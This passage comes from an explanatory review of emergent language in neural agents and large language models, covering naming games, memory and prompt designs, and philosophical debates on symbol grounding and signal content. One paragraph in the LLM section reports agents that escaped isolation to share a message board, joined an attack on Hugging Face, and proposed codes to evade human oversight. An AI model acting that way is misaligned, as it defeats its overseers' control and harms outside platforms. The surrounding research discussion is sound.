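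Researchers have since added several of the missing conditions. In Toquebiau and colleagues' populations, agents that took turns speaking and listening, with one network for both roles, developed a common vocabulary, but their messages were only one symbol long. According to *NeLLCom-X*, a 2023 study by Michel and colleagues found that larger groups developed more compositional languages once the researchers tied each listener to a speaker. Galke and Raviv review three mismatches between people and neural agents, in word length, compositional structure and the effect of group size, and conclude that suitable additions resolved all of them. They see this as evidence about the pressures that also act on human learners.

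These experiments show that a mechanism can produce a property of human language, but not that it did so in human history. Researchers made each addition knowing which human property was missing, and they could keep adjusting the design until that property appeared. To show that a mechanism was responsible in human history, they would have to rule out the alternatives, and they keep finding more of them in simulations. Compositional codes became more common when Kottur and colleagues erased the answerer's memory, when Li and Bowling replaced listeners, and when Ren and colleagues passed the language through generations. According to Galke and Raviv, the effect of group size appears either when agents learn at different speeds or when their speaking and listening depend on each other. Human communities have different learners and also people who both speak and listen, so the simulations alone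 can't show which of these matters.

Simulations are better for showing that an explanation of human language is incomplete than for confirming it. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents needed to describe new things, but they often did so with codes whose parts had no separate meanings. This need alone therefore does not force every kind of learner to develop a compositional code, and it may not be enough to explain why human language is compositional. This result may not apply to people, though, who would probably find non-compositional codes very hard to learn.

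Evidence about how human language developed has to come from people, and some of the simulations can be checked against it. The colour experiment compared its agents with 110 real languages, and the agents did not match them on light and dark. Researchers found the trade-off between word order and case in human learners before anyone looked for it in neural networks. No such check exists for the earliest stages of language. The agents begin with a channel that carries distinct symbols, a partner that attends to them and, in most games, a shared reward. A theory of the origin of language has to explain, in large part, how the ancestors of humans acquired the equivalents of these.

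## Language games between large language models

The agents in the experiments described so far begin with random weights or an empty vocabulary. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, is trained on an enormous amount of human writing before its first game, so it can use words such as "red" and "square" and follow written instructions about partners and points. Two such models can still form a new convention, such as using "ginu" for a certain shape, but they attach the new word to something they could already describe.

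In most of these experiments, the researchers freeze the models' weights. A model can then learn only through its prompt, the text it receives before each answer, which may include a record of earlier games. Without that record, it starts each game as if it had never played.

### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a naming game between language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Their usual population had 24 agents, all copies of one model. A program repeatedly drew two at random, and each picked one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice.

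The researchers told the model that two players were playing 100 rounds and that each wanted as many points as possible. Under the rules in the prompt, both players would gain 100 points for picking the same letter and lose 50 for picking different ones. The prompt then listed the agent's last five games, with both choices, the payoffs and the running score. The prompt did not mention a population, so an agent could not know that its partner kept changing. The researchers shuffled the list of letters for every agent in every game so that no letter could benefit from its position.

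Two agents succeed in this game by picking the same letter, as in Wang and colleagues' coordination game. There is no object for the letter to name, and neither agent is a speaker or a listener. The experiment can therefore show how a population settles on an arbitrary convention, but not how a word comes to refer to something.

Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents settled on one letter by the fifteenth population round, a unit of time that grows with the number of agents. Agents running Llama 2, the oldest of the four models, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement in a similar number of population rounds, as did agents choosing from all 26 letters. Success rates rose much as they do in the minimal naming game, although each agent was rewarded only for agreeing with its partner.

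### A bias that appears only with experience

Runs ended in some letters more often than others, even though all letters earned the same reward. With the whole alphabet, Llama 3 populations converged on A because a Llama 3 agent with no history overwhelmingly picks A. The ten-letter list left A out, yet populations still favoured certain letters, even with Llama 2 and Claude, whose individual agents showed no significant preference among the ten.

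To find the cause, Flint Ashery and colleagues limited the choice to the letters Q and M. The first two columns below show what single agents chose before they had any history, and how many of 40 populations then settled on M. The last two cover a second experiment, in which some agents kept using the other letter.

| Model | First choice is M (%) | Populations settling on M, of 40 | Stubborn agents needed to overturn M (%) | Stubborn agents needed to overturn Q (%) |
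|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1 | 36 | 67 | 46 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7 | 40 | 12.5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8 | 40 | 42 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2 | 26 | 21 | 21 |

None of the first choices differs significantly from an even split. Llama 3 agents leaned slightly towards Q at first, but all their populations settled on M. The result is least certain for Claude, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as its 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time.

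The bias comes from how agents respond to their history. After one game, a Llama 3.1 agent repeats a successful letter 99.4 per cent of the time and switches after a failure 97.3 per cent of the time, and the two letters are still chosen about equally often. The bias appears after two failures. If the agent played M and then Q while its partners played Q and then M, it picks M next in 85 per cent of cases. With the letters reversed, it picks Q in only 45 per cent. Averaged over the eight most common histories, agents choose M 56 per cent of the time in their third game. From then on they meet M more often, succeed with it more often and repeat it, so its lead grows.

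Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that individual agents lack. That is slightly misleading, since each agent has the lopsided response to two failures. But testing a single agent with an empty memory, the obvious way to look for bias, cannot reveal it. Training the model as an assistant does not seem to be the cause either. A version of Llama 3.1 without that training initially showed no preference between two random strings, but chose one of them 63 per cent of the time in its second game.

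In the second experiment, the researchers started each population in full agreement and then introduced agents that always used the other letter. Experiments with people had found that about 25 per cent of a group was needed to overturn a convention. Among the language models, the share ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in 48, to 67 per cent. Llama 3.1 populations that began by agreeing on Q switched to M without any agents committed to M. In Lewis's game the two signalling systems are equally stable, but among these agents a convention's stability depends on the model's own bias towards one letter.

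### Did the models already know the game?

These models' training data probably includes research on coordination games. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) therefore suspect that the agents were reproducing a result they had learned in training. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and recognised that a player should repeat a choice that has worked, and many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that the simulation's code keeps only the matched word after a success, which makes repeating it trivial. They would be more persuaded by a game that could not have appeared in any model's training data.

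In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the rule as a standard part of the naming game. They also asked the models whether they faced one partner or a population, and every model answered that there were two players. A player who believed this and always kept the first letter that worked would make it harder for the population to agree on one, because different pairs start with different letters. Knowing the game also gives a player no reason to prefer M to Q, or to abandon Q after everybody has agreed on it.

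Barrie and Törnberg seem right about the rule the agents followed, and Flint Ashery and colleagues about the outcome. The models did not have to discover that repeating a successful choice works, but which letter won, and how firmly the group kept to it, depended on the particular games they played, which no textbook describes.

### Invented words for shapes

In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) had two Llama 3 agents play language games about 27 objects. The objects had one of three shapes and one of three colours, and came in ones, twos or threes. The agents saw written descriptions of them, not pictures. Each agent began with a list of 15 objects and random words for them, such as "watopo", and everything it learned was stored in that list. After each game, the word the speaker had used replaced the old entry for the object.

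The agents picked the right object in about 70 per cent of games at first and 75 per cent later, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Their words also became more regular. In the most regular language, "ginupepi" meant two of the second shape, "ginupitite" three of the second shape, and "wipupepi" two of the third. The agent could combine these parts to name objects outside its list. But the language had nearly stopped marking colour, so "ginupitite" meant three of the second shape whether they were orange, green or blue.

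Kouwenhoven and colleagues then passed languages down six chains of eight generations. Later agents reproduced the words they were taught far more accurately, as people do in iterated learning experiments. Unlike people's words, these grew longer. The researchers attribute this to a lack of strain on memory, since a Llama 3 prompt can hold about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the agents never filled it. The share of distinct words among all those an agent produced fell from 71 to 52 per cent, which probably explains part of the gain in accuracy, because a language with fewer words is easier to copy. Later agents did not communicate any better.

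### Notebooks and short memories

Memory design is the whole subject of Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*. Two copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini played 200 rounds about eight objects, which were red or blue, circles or squares, small or large. The listener chose among four candidates. All agents saw their last 20 games, and some also kept a private notebook of up to 150 words, which they rewrote after every round. The table gives results for the last 50 rounds, averaged over eight runs in the first row and three in the others:

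| Possible messages | Success with notebook (%) | Success without (%) | Objects sharing a message, with notebook (%) | Objects sharing a message, without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54 | 54 | 61 | 80 |
| 25 | 87 | 75 | 33 | 63 |
| 64 | 76 | 58 | 17 | 83 |

With eight messages for eight objects, each object needs its own message. If two objects share one, both agents have to find the unused message and agree on it, which they rarely did. Spare messages make this easier, as they did for Barrett's urn players. With 64 messages, agents without notebooks seem to have lost track of their own code, and showing them 40 past games instead of 20 made no difference.

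Giving agents a notebook improved their success more than it improved the structure of their codes. At 25 messages, topographic similarity was 0.10 with a notebook and 0.38 without. The codes that looked more regular were also more ambiguous, and listeners used the four candidates to resolve the ambiguity. Most agents used lookup tables, but one sender wrote down a compositional rule, with A for red, C for blue, D for circle and E for square, and mentioned size only when necessary. Late in the game, some senders with notebooks reused old messages for new objects, so what their listeners had learned was no longer correct.

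These differences come from few runs, and the researchers helped the agents considerably by instructing the sender to reuse its codes and to give different objects different codes. The agents therefore did not have to discover that pooling is a bad idea.

### Writing the code into the prompt

Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, used GLM-5 as the speaker and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the listener. A third model read an agent's games and their scores and proposed new instructions, and an optimiser kept those that scored better. Each agent's optimiser used only that agent's games.

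The objects were strings of four letters, such as "zjvx", and the messages were strings of twelve symbols, each g or m. In the code that emerged, each letter had its own block of three symbols, so "zjvx" became "ggm mgm gmm mmm". The pair succeeded on 90.6 per cent of trials with new objects when given the rewritten prompts and no record of past games, compared with 33.3 per cent with the original prompts. A listener that noticed repeated blocks without knowing what they meant would succeed on 58.9 per cent.

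This code is written in plain words in both prompts. It is less clear whether the two agents negotiated it, because Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the prompts for both, and that model's habits may account for part of the agreement. They do not account for all of it, since the success rate was only 45.1 per cent when the agents had no record of games during training.

In a second game, messages were too short to give each letter its own block of symbols. Each object was three letters long, drawn from a set of six letters. Each letter would have needed three symbols, or nine in total, but messages had only eight. A speaker could still treat the object as a number in base six and send it in binary. The original method succeeded 11.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance. When the researchers gave the listener the speaker's rule, it worked out the reverse calculation and succeeded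 96.8 per cent of the time, so it could use the code but had failed to discover it. Anand and colleagues then penalised the speaker for reusing messages, kept successful games in the listener's memory for longer, and trained the speaker first. One run in ten succeeded, at 87.8 per cent, and the other nine averaged 14.1 per cent. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the listener's prompt, all four runs succeeded.

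### Players without a language

*Math Takes Two* (Cooper and Cooper, 2026) tests whether agents can invent numbers from nothing, so it excludes every model trained on human language or mathematics. In its benchmark, a speaker sees a picture of objects, some of them in rows and columns, and describes it in at most eight characters. The listener then picks one of four pictures. The test includes kinds of objects and quantities that the players have not encountered before.

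The best network, which learned by adjusting its weights, got 72 per cent right, while ten pairs of people got 87 per cent. When a question combined a new kind of object with a new number, the network got 38.5 per cent and the people 69.2 per cent. Like language models, the people brought earlier knowledge to the game, which accounts for part of their lead. They could already count, and the characters they had to use included 0, 1, 2, + and \*, which Cooper and Cooper chose partly to help them. The networks had the advantage that their speaking and listening halves trained together as one system.

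### Learning from people and learning from text

Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?*, argue that language models learn without an essential part of human language learning, which is inferring what a speaker intends. A child who hears "bear-gone" as a stuffed animal disappears guesses the meaning from the situation. After hearing "ball-gone" as a ball disappears, the child compares the two phrases and works out what "gone" contributes. The child needs both to read intentions and to find patterns. A model trained on text learns only the patterns, because text records which words occur together but not why somebody said them. People do consider why somebody said something, so if a colleague mentions that the door was locked this morning, they infer that it usually isn't. Beuls and Van Eecke trace several weaknesses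 to this gap, including invented facts, poor logical and pragmatic reasoning, and a need for vast amounts of text.

Some of the results above fit the argument. Kouwenhoven's agents let colour drop out of their language, and Talebirad's senders changed codes that their listeners relied on, as if being understood had little influence on them. But a notebook or a better prompt greatly improved communication without changing how the model had learned language, which suggests that much of the trouble came from what the agents could remember. The point about logic has held up least well, because it rests on models from 2024 and earlier, and Anand's listener did base-six arithmetic almost without error once it had the rule.

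An objection in principle also comes from *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), which argues that predicting the next word of a text well requires guessing what its author believes and wants, so a model can pick up communicative intentions in a narrow sense from text alone. Beuls and Van Eecke could answer that the games between language models do not test their main claim. Every object in those games reached the models as text, and the models had already learned a language outside the games, so a model that calls a written "red circle" by a new name is translating.

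Models trained on images as well as text come closer to the child's situation, and Beuls and Van Eecke accept that images ease the limits of learning from text alone. A map, for example, shows distances that are hard to put into words. But they doubt that the usual mix of texts, pictures, recordings and videos resembles a child's experience, though they mention one model trained on 61 hours of video and sound from a camera on a toddler's head. Even that model learned from recordings of the toddler's interactions, without interacting with anyone itself.

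Training from reward gives a model's outputs consequences, but the reward is a proxy for successful communication, and a model may learn to raise the reward without communicating any better. Beuls and Van Eecke compare this to a shop that pays its staff by how often the front door opens. The staff could keep customers out and spend all day opening and closing the door. A naming game partly avoids this problem because its reward depends on what the partner does.

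Language models that act on their own have also communicated outside these games. Anand and colleagues recount an evaluation at OpenAI in which agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Although these agents had learned language mostly from text, they used it to get things done together in a shared situation, which is how Beuls and Van Eecke describe human communication. Anand and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Beltoft and colleagues in which some agents on a social platform proposed new languages to save tokens, and others proposed codes that would escape human oversight.

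## Do these experiments solve the symbol grounding problem?

Harnad asked how a symbol could be about something for the system that uses it, and not just for the people who interpret it. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, answered that groups of robots playing language games already have such symbols. For him, the decisive difference was that the agents in his games make up their own words, while a language model gets its words from people.

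Steels calls a symbol grounded when its user has a method for deciding which things it applies to, such as a classifier that works on camera images. He leaves aside words like "serendipity" and "holy water", for which no perceptual method exists. He does not accept every robot with such a method as a solution. In the early 1970s the robot Shakey could obey an order to go to the next room and approach a big pyramid, but its programmers had decided what "big" and "pyramid" should mean and written those meanings into the program. Steels also rejects later robots that learned concepts from examples, because people chose the examples and took the words from a human language.

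His argument that language games do better has six steps:

1. The agents have bodies. They perceive the world through their own sensors and act without remote control.
2. They have a task, such as drawing a partner's attention to an object, and the task makes some differences between objects matter.
3. They make their own categories. They start with none and add or adjust one when they can't tell the topic from the other objects.
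4. They make their own words from random syllables, and a word spreads only if other agents adopt it.
5. They adjust words and categories after every game, so that different agents' systems become similar enough to work together.
6. Their success rises from chance to almost every game, which could not happen if the earlier steps had failed.

Steels concludes that the symbols are grounded for the agents themselves, because no human programmed in or taught the symbols or their meanings. His example is the colour guessing game that he and Belpaeme had simulated, now played by humanoid robots that walk up to a table of colour samples.

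### Harnad's own proposal

In 1990, Harnad sketched a solution that explains something different from Steels's. It begins with iconic representations, analogue copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses. An agent can judge how alike two horses look by laying one copy over another. To recognize that both are horses, the agent needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things it might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from images paired with their names.

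A name attached to such a representation picks out horses, but Harnad thought that a set of such names was still only "an inert taxonomy". The names become symbols when the agent can combine them. If an agent has learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience, and somebody tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognise the first zebra it meets. "Zebra" gets its connection to the world from those two words, and Harnad thought the rest of a language could grow in the same way.

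Harnad does not explain where a vocabulary comes from, because his learner gets the names of things from a teacher. Steels does explain this, but none of his agents uses two colour words to define a third.

### How well the six steps hold up

The body matters less than the first step suggests. Steels often used the same robots for many agents by loading one agent's memory after another, and the simulated version of the colour game used no robots. In the discussion printed with his chapter, the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro remarked that people could play the game sitting around a table. Steels replied that they would still need to see and point, and that languages distinguish "your left" from "my left" because speakers have bodies in different places. That is a good reason to use robots to study words for position, but for colour words it seems enough that each agent gets its information through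 its own senses.

Steels and Belpaeme's experiments directly support the claim about categories. Their agents formed different colour categories when they learned alone and similar ones when they also had to talk, so the game did shape the categories. The categories also depended on which samples the researchers chose. Steels notes that if his team put only shades of blue on the table, the robots would develop very fine distinctions among blues. But any learner's categories depend on its surroundings, and the robots did not know in advance which colours they would see.

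The evidence of emergence is strongest for the words. Nobody at the laboratory chose "wabado" as the name for a certain colour, and another run would have produced a different word.

The weakest part of Steels's argument is his use of success in the game as the "objective test" of his claim. Some neural agents succeeded on photographs with a code that worked nearly as well on random noise, and other pairs succeeded although each agent would have misread its own signals. A high success rate therefore shows that the words help the listener choose, but not what the words are about. This is less of a problem for Steels's own agents, because researchers can inspect their memories and see which region of colours goes with each word.

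### No meaning built in, none from outside

Three years before Steels announced his solution, Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight others in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* and rejected them all. They judged each by what they call the zero semantical commitment condition, under which an agent must not start with any meanings built in and no one may supply them from outside. The agent may have other resources of its own, including sensors, computing procedures and the ability to learn.

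Taddeo and Floridi argue that Harnad's proposal fails because of its neural networks. If a teacher trains a network with labelled pictures, the labels carry the teacher's meanings. If the network looks for patterns without labels, its designer has still built in a bias towards some patterns, and somebody has to check whether the patterns it finds make sense. They also rejected a system that used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, because the programmer had decided what counted as a goal, a success and a reward. By that standard, nearly every experiment with neural agents since 2016 fails as well.

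Paul Vogt, who had worked with Steels, made one of the eight proposals, a guessing game played by robots. Taddeo and Floridi object that the game only spreads meanings that the robots must already have, and compare it to giving a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary to more people. The comparison is unfair because the robots have cameras and form categories from what they see before they name anything. The objection to Harnad's networks would still apply to how the robots form those categories.

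The condition is easier to judge beside a list of what designers do supply:

| Supplied by the designers | Example | What happened when researchers varied it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and features | The Talking Heads agents measured colour, brightness, position, size and shape | Agents with different random halves of 20 sensors still succeeded in 86 per cent of games but often preferred different words |
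| The game | Who speaks, when to point, and what counts as success | Agents in different games developed different kinds of code |
| The reward | 1 for the right object, 0 or −1 for the wrong one | Agents in the Metropolis-Hastings game agreed on names without any reward |
| Feedback that reveals the topic | The speaker points after a failure | The Talking Heads agents formed no language while pointing was very unreliable |
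| Pretrained vision | Lazaridou and colleagues' agents saw photographs through a network that had learned to classify pictures | Agents that trained their own vision networks also succeeded, though at first with a code that worked on noise |

Pretrained vision violates the condition most clearly. People chose the classes that the network learned, so some human categories were built into the agents' vision before the first game. The condition allows the agents' sensors. Pointing is in between, since it tells the listener which object the speaker meant but not whether the word refers to its colour, its width or its place on the board. The Talking Heads agents disagreed about such distinctions for a long time.

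The line is much harder to draw for built-in procedures. Taddeo and Floridi also discuss a robot that plots its distance from an object against time and groups similar curves, and so learns to distinguish chasing from escaping. They reject this as a solution because the programmer supplied the axes of the graph. But every sensor outputs its measurements in some format, and if a format counts as a meaning, no machine could meet the condition. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that nothing can satisfy the condition, including the solution that Taddeo and Floridi later proposed.

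Children would have trouble meeting this condition too, since they are born with colour vision, hunger and a liking for faces. If built-in goals rule out meaning, they rule it out for people. Taddeo and Floridi could answer that they are asking how meaning begins, and that an explanation which starts from a built-in goal is incomplete. This seems right, and it makes the condition useful for identifying what an experiment leaves unexplained, but the condition is still a poor test of whether the agents' words mean anything.

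Steels faced a similar question when the roboticist Deb Roy asked him, in the discussion of his chapter, what was innate in his agents. Steels said that the agents started from scratch, because "we didn't put anything in", and that the basic machinery was innate, such as a memory that links words and meanings in both directions and an ability to deal with sequences. He was evidently thinking of words and categories, since his chapter describes the script, samples and scoring that his team supplied. In effect, he was saying that a designer may supply ways of learning as long as the results are the agents' own. Taddeo and Floridi allow similar resources, but they would count the goal of the game as a meaning and he would not.

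### From labels to relations among symbols

Cangelosi (2011), in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, divides the problem into three parts. Agents have to connect symbols to things in the world, come to share those symbols with one another, and relate the symbols to each other in a system. He agrees with Steels that researchers had made much progress on the first two, and names Talking Heads as his example. But he thinks "the problem has not really been solved at all" for the relations among symbols.

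Cangelosi takes his distinction between an index and a symbol from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. An index is tied to the thing it indicates, as smoke is to fire. An animal's alarm call, or a small child's "doggy" at the sight of a dog, works much like an index. Cangelosi holds that a word becomes a symbol through its links to other words, which let speakers produce new sentences and talk about things they can't point at. He complains that robot experiments with grammar mostly gave the agents ready-made grammatical categories, a shortcut that grounding was supposed to avoid.

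Taddeo and Floridi describe a small version of the zebra example that Cangelosi worked on with Harnad. A neural network with a simulated retina of 49 units first learned to sort circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, and then to name them. In the last stage, it learned new words purely from pairings with names it already knew, such as "symmetric" with "square" and "asymmetric" with "rectangle". The new words became connected to shapes on the retina because the old ones already were. But a trainer who knew the right answers taught every stage, so the experiment showed how grounding can pass from one word to another, not how agents could ground words by themselves.

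Later agents have made partial progress. Ren and colleagues' agents could describe new objects by combining a colour symbol with a shape symbol, but they did not use such a message to introduce a third word, as "horse" and "stripes" introduce "zebra". Large language models, by contrast, handle relations among words extremely well, but they learned both the words and the relations from human writing.

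Cangelosi ends with nine open challenges. He asks why, if the grounding problem is solved, nobody had built a robot that learns language as children do. He also asks whether the change from labels to symbols is gradual or sudden, how an agent could ground "beauty" or "time", and how it could learn words such as "if" and "the", which don't refer to anything visible. His list also includes numbers, and the networks in Cooper and Cooper's picture game, which invented messages for quantities, have made a start on that challenge.

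### What a signal tells about the world

Both sides in this dispute speak of meaning without measuring it. Skyrms, in his work on Lewis's signalling game, proposed a measure that needs no interpreter. The content of a signal is how much it changes the probability of each state of the world. For a signal m and a state t, the entry is

log₂ [P(t | m) / P(t)],

where P(t) is the probability of the state in general and P(t | m) its probability when the speaker has sent m. A positive entry means that the signal makes the state more likely, and zero means that it makes no difference.

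In Lewis's game with two equally likely states, the content of m1 depends on the speaker's habits:

| Speaker's use of m1 | Entry for t1 | Entry for t2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always in t1, never in t2 | log₂ (1 / 0.5) = 1 | −∞ |
| 90 per cent of the time in t1, 10 per cent in t2 | log₂ (0.9 / 0.5) = 0.85 | log₂ (0.1 / 0.5) = −2.32 |
| Always in both | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows pooling, where the signal has no content. Content also depends on how common the states are. If t1 occurs nine times in ten and the speaker never errs, m1 has an entry of 0.15 for t1, while m2 has 3.32 for t2, because a signal for a rare state changes the probabilities more than a signal for a common one.

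Skyrms derives something like a statement from these numbers by listing the states that the signal leaves possible. In the first row, m1 rules out t2, so its content is that t1 is the case. In the second row, m1 rules out nothing, so there is no statement to derive.

The measure doesn't depend on whether the signal benefits anyone. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, by the philosophers Nicholas Shea, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, gives the example of a speaker with a separate signal for each state and a listener who always responds with the worst possible act. By this measure, the signals have the same content as they would with a competent listener.

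### Signals that are wrong

On Skyrms's account of content, a signal can't be false, as Birch proves in *Propositional content in signalling systems*. Godfrey-Smith had also noticed this problem. A false signal would have to rule out a state and yet occur in that state, but a signal rules out a state only if the speaker never sends it in that state. Vervet monkeys, for example, give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and occasionally one gives the leopard call on seeing a cheetah. Most people would call this a mistake, but on Skyrms's account the call's content is then "leopard or cheetah", which is true.

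An obvious repair is to let a signal rule out a state when its probability falls to, say, 1 per cent or less. Birch thinks this creates too serious a problem, for reasons that go back to the philosopher Fred Dretske. A call might make it 99 per cent likely that there is a leopard and 99 per cent likely that the predator is close, but only 98 per cent likely that both are true. The call would then carry each piece of information separately but not the two together.

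Birch prefers to define a signal's content as the information it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's present habits. A separating equilibrium is a stable arrangement in which each state of the world has its own signal. At the equilibrium nearest to the speaker in the table's second row, m1 is used only in t1, so m1 means t1 and its occasional use in t2 is an error. The account does not determine what a signal means when a speaker uses both signals equally often in both states, because the two separating equilibria are then equally near. Birch admits that "nearest" can be defined in several ways and that some games have no separating equilibrium.

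Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao keep Skyrms's kind of content and add a second, functional content, which consists of the states that explain why the speaker and the listener keep using the signal. These are the states in which the signal is in use and both players earn more than they would without any signals. Suppose the speaker in the second row makes its 10 per cent of mistakes because of a faulty camera, and can't avoid them. Without signals, the listener would be right half the time. When it hears m1 and does a1, it earns more than that in t1 and less in t2, so the functional content of m1 is t1 alone.

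A signal's informational content and its functional content can differ sharply. In Barrett's pooled urn pair, m2 stood for both t2 and t3, and by the informational measure it favours them equally. The listener answered m2 with a2 62 per cent of the time and with a3 the rest. Guessing would succeed a third of the time, so m2 improved on guessing by a large margin in t2 and a small one in t3, and its functional content is 0.86 for t2 and 0.14 for t3. If the listener had chosen a2 more than two-thirds of the time, only t2 would be part of the functional content.

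Functional content also allows for deceit. In one of Shea and colleagues' examples, males of high or low quality can make a courtship display, which lowers the payoff of low-quality males more. Females gain from mating with high-quality males and lose from mating with the others. In one stable arrangement, half of the displaying males are of low quality and females accept half of all displays. Because the display rules out neither kind of male, it states nothing on Skyrms's account. But females benefit from accepting it only when the male is of high quality, so its functional content is that he is of high quality. A low-quality male who displays is therefore sending a false signal. Birch had avoided explaining error by function because a deceiver's signals work well for the deceiver. Functional content avoids this problem by counting only the states in which both sides gain.

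### Describing and commanding

Skyrms's measure applies to acts as well as states, but in a perfect signalling system it does not distinguish a report from an order, as in Wittgenstein's two uses of "Five slabs". The signal m1 raises the probability of state t1 from one half to 1, and it raises the probability of act a1 by the same amount. By this measure, m1 means "the state is t1" as much as it means "do a1".

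The amount of information a signal carries about the state differs from the amount it carries about the act only in lopsided cases. If the speaker tosses a coin to choose its signal and the listener obeys, the signal carries information about the act and none about the state, which makes it a pure command. If the listener combines the signal with something only it can see, the signal may carry information about the state and none about the act, like a description. But an order that nobody obeys carries no information about any act, and it is still an order. Shea and colleagues cite the philosopher Simon Huttegger's work on the distinction between commands and descriptions as another sign that content depends on what signals are for. In the simplest games, there may be no fact about which of the two a signal is. A vervet's leopard call makes other vervets run for the trees, and nothing in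 their behaviour seems to settle whether it is a warning about a leopard or an instruction to climb.

### One invented word

One of Botoko Ekila and colleagues' agents used the word "demoxu" mostly for small spheres, which shows how far an emergent word meets these standards.

The object causes the word through the sensor values it produces. Large constant errors in the sensors did not harm communication, even though they gave two agents different numbers for the same object. This counts against the objection that the cause is only a set of numbers, because the agents still had the objects in common.

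The word "demoxu" also helps the agents win games, and they drop words that don't. But it matters less to them than an alarm call does to a vervet, which may die if it misunderstands the call, whereas an agent that misunderstands "demoxu" lowers a score. Once the game is over, the agent has no use for the word. Müller suggests that the grounding problem needs rethinking with regard to the role of a system's goals, and in these experiments the goal belongs to the researchers.

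An agent can use a word wrongly. If a momentary fault makes a large cube look tiny, the agent may call it "demoxu", and its partner will point to something else. On the functional account this is an error, because the agents kept the word for its success in picking out small things. They respond to the error by lowering the word's score. They have no reason to lie, because they win or lose together. It is harder to say exactly what a word is true of. Birch concedes that outside simple models it is difficult to say what the relevant states are. Here, "small sphere" and "small thing that fills most of its box" agree on most of the objects the agents see.

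The question remains whether "demoxu" means anything to the agent, or only to the people who read its memory. Functional content does not depend on a reader, so in one defensible sense the word has a meaning that nobody assigned. But signals between bacteria also have meaning in this sense, and few people think that bacteria understand them.

### Searle's objection

Searle thought that no program could understand anything, whatever it was connected to. Steels quotes his view that intentionality, the property mental states have of being about things, is "a biological phenomenon", probably as dependent on its particular chemistry as lactation or photosynthesis. Steels accepts that if Searle is right, experiments with robots cannot solve the grounding problem.

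Steels replies that Searle is looking for the wrong kind of explanation. He distinguishes things that depend on their material, as oil floats on water because of its density, from things that depend on how their parts work together. Money is in the second group because the metal in coins doesn't explain it, and the economy carried on when the euro replaced the franc and the lira. Steels puts meaning in this group too, and adds that even photosynthesis can run on different materials.

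The examples show that some processes don't depend on what they are made of, but not that meaning is one of them. Other processes do depend on it, and a computer model of lactation produces no milk. If a word's meaning is its role in an activity, as Wittgenstein suggested, then meaning, like money, doesn't depend on its material, and Steels has a strong case. If meaning also requires that somebody experiences or understands something, the language games don't address that requirement.

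An older reply to Searle's Chinese Room argument is that the man in the room lacks a robot's cameras and limbs. Searle answered that a camera would only send more symbols into the room, which the man could process without knowing where they came from. Harnad's design is less open to this objection because its icons are analogue copies of sensory input, and their shape constrains what the system may do with its symbols. But Steels's agents turn each image into a list of numbers almost at once, and the man could carry out every later step by following a rulebook.

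Harnad claimed less than Steels. He proposed testing whether a system can recognise, name and describe everything its symbols refer to. A system that passed would have meanings that did not depend on an outside interpreter, but he wrote that this would be "no guarantee" of subjective meaning, only as close to a guarantee as anyone could hope to get. He also required the system's abilities to be on a human scale, which excludes an agent with 50 words for coloured solids.

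### Signals about the sender

Most emergent words are about objects. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, asked whether agents would also develop signals about themselves. In their game, each of two agents has a private state with three possible values, which it sees only at the first of ten steps. At every step it chooses one action that depends on its own state and another that depends on its partner's. It can send one of six symbols or stay silent, and sending a symbol slightly reduces its reward. The agents have separate networks and learn only from reward.

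The agents' messages carried information almost entirely about the sender's own state. With messages, agents acted correctly on their partner's state 91 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent, or chance, without them. As Wu and Xiao say, this follows from the task.

The more surprising result came from giving each agent an echo of its own last message, which the program replaced with a random symbol a quarter of the time. When the researchers forced a mismatch between the message and its echo, the sender became 23 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step. Agents whose echo came from a different game learned to ignore it. Agents that received both players' messages in random order, without labels showing who sent which, still reacted much more strongly to changes in their own. The partner was about 8 percentage points more accurate with the sender's follow-up message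 than when the researchers replaced it with a symbol from another game. If the sender's state had changed in the meantime, the sender reported the new state instead of repeating its old message.

This bears on whether an agent can misuse a word. In the naming game, an agent learns of a mistake from its partner's behaviour. These agents could compare the symbol that came back with the one they had meant to send. From the network's internal activity, the researchers could identify the intended symbol without error, but could identify the symbol sent only 75 per cent of the time. An agent that keeps track of the difference has its own standard, though a modest one, for judging whether a message went wrong. Under ordinary conditions, only three of the ten pairs often signalled an error after a corrupted echo.

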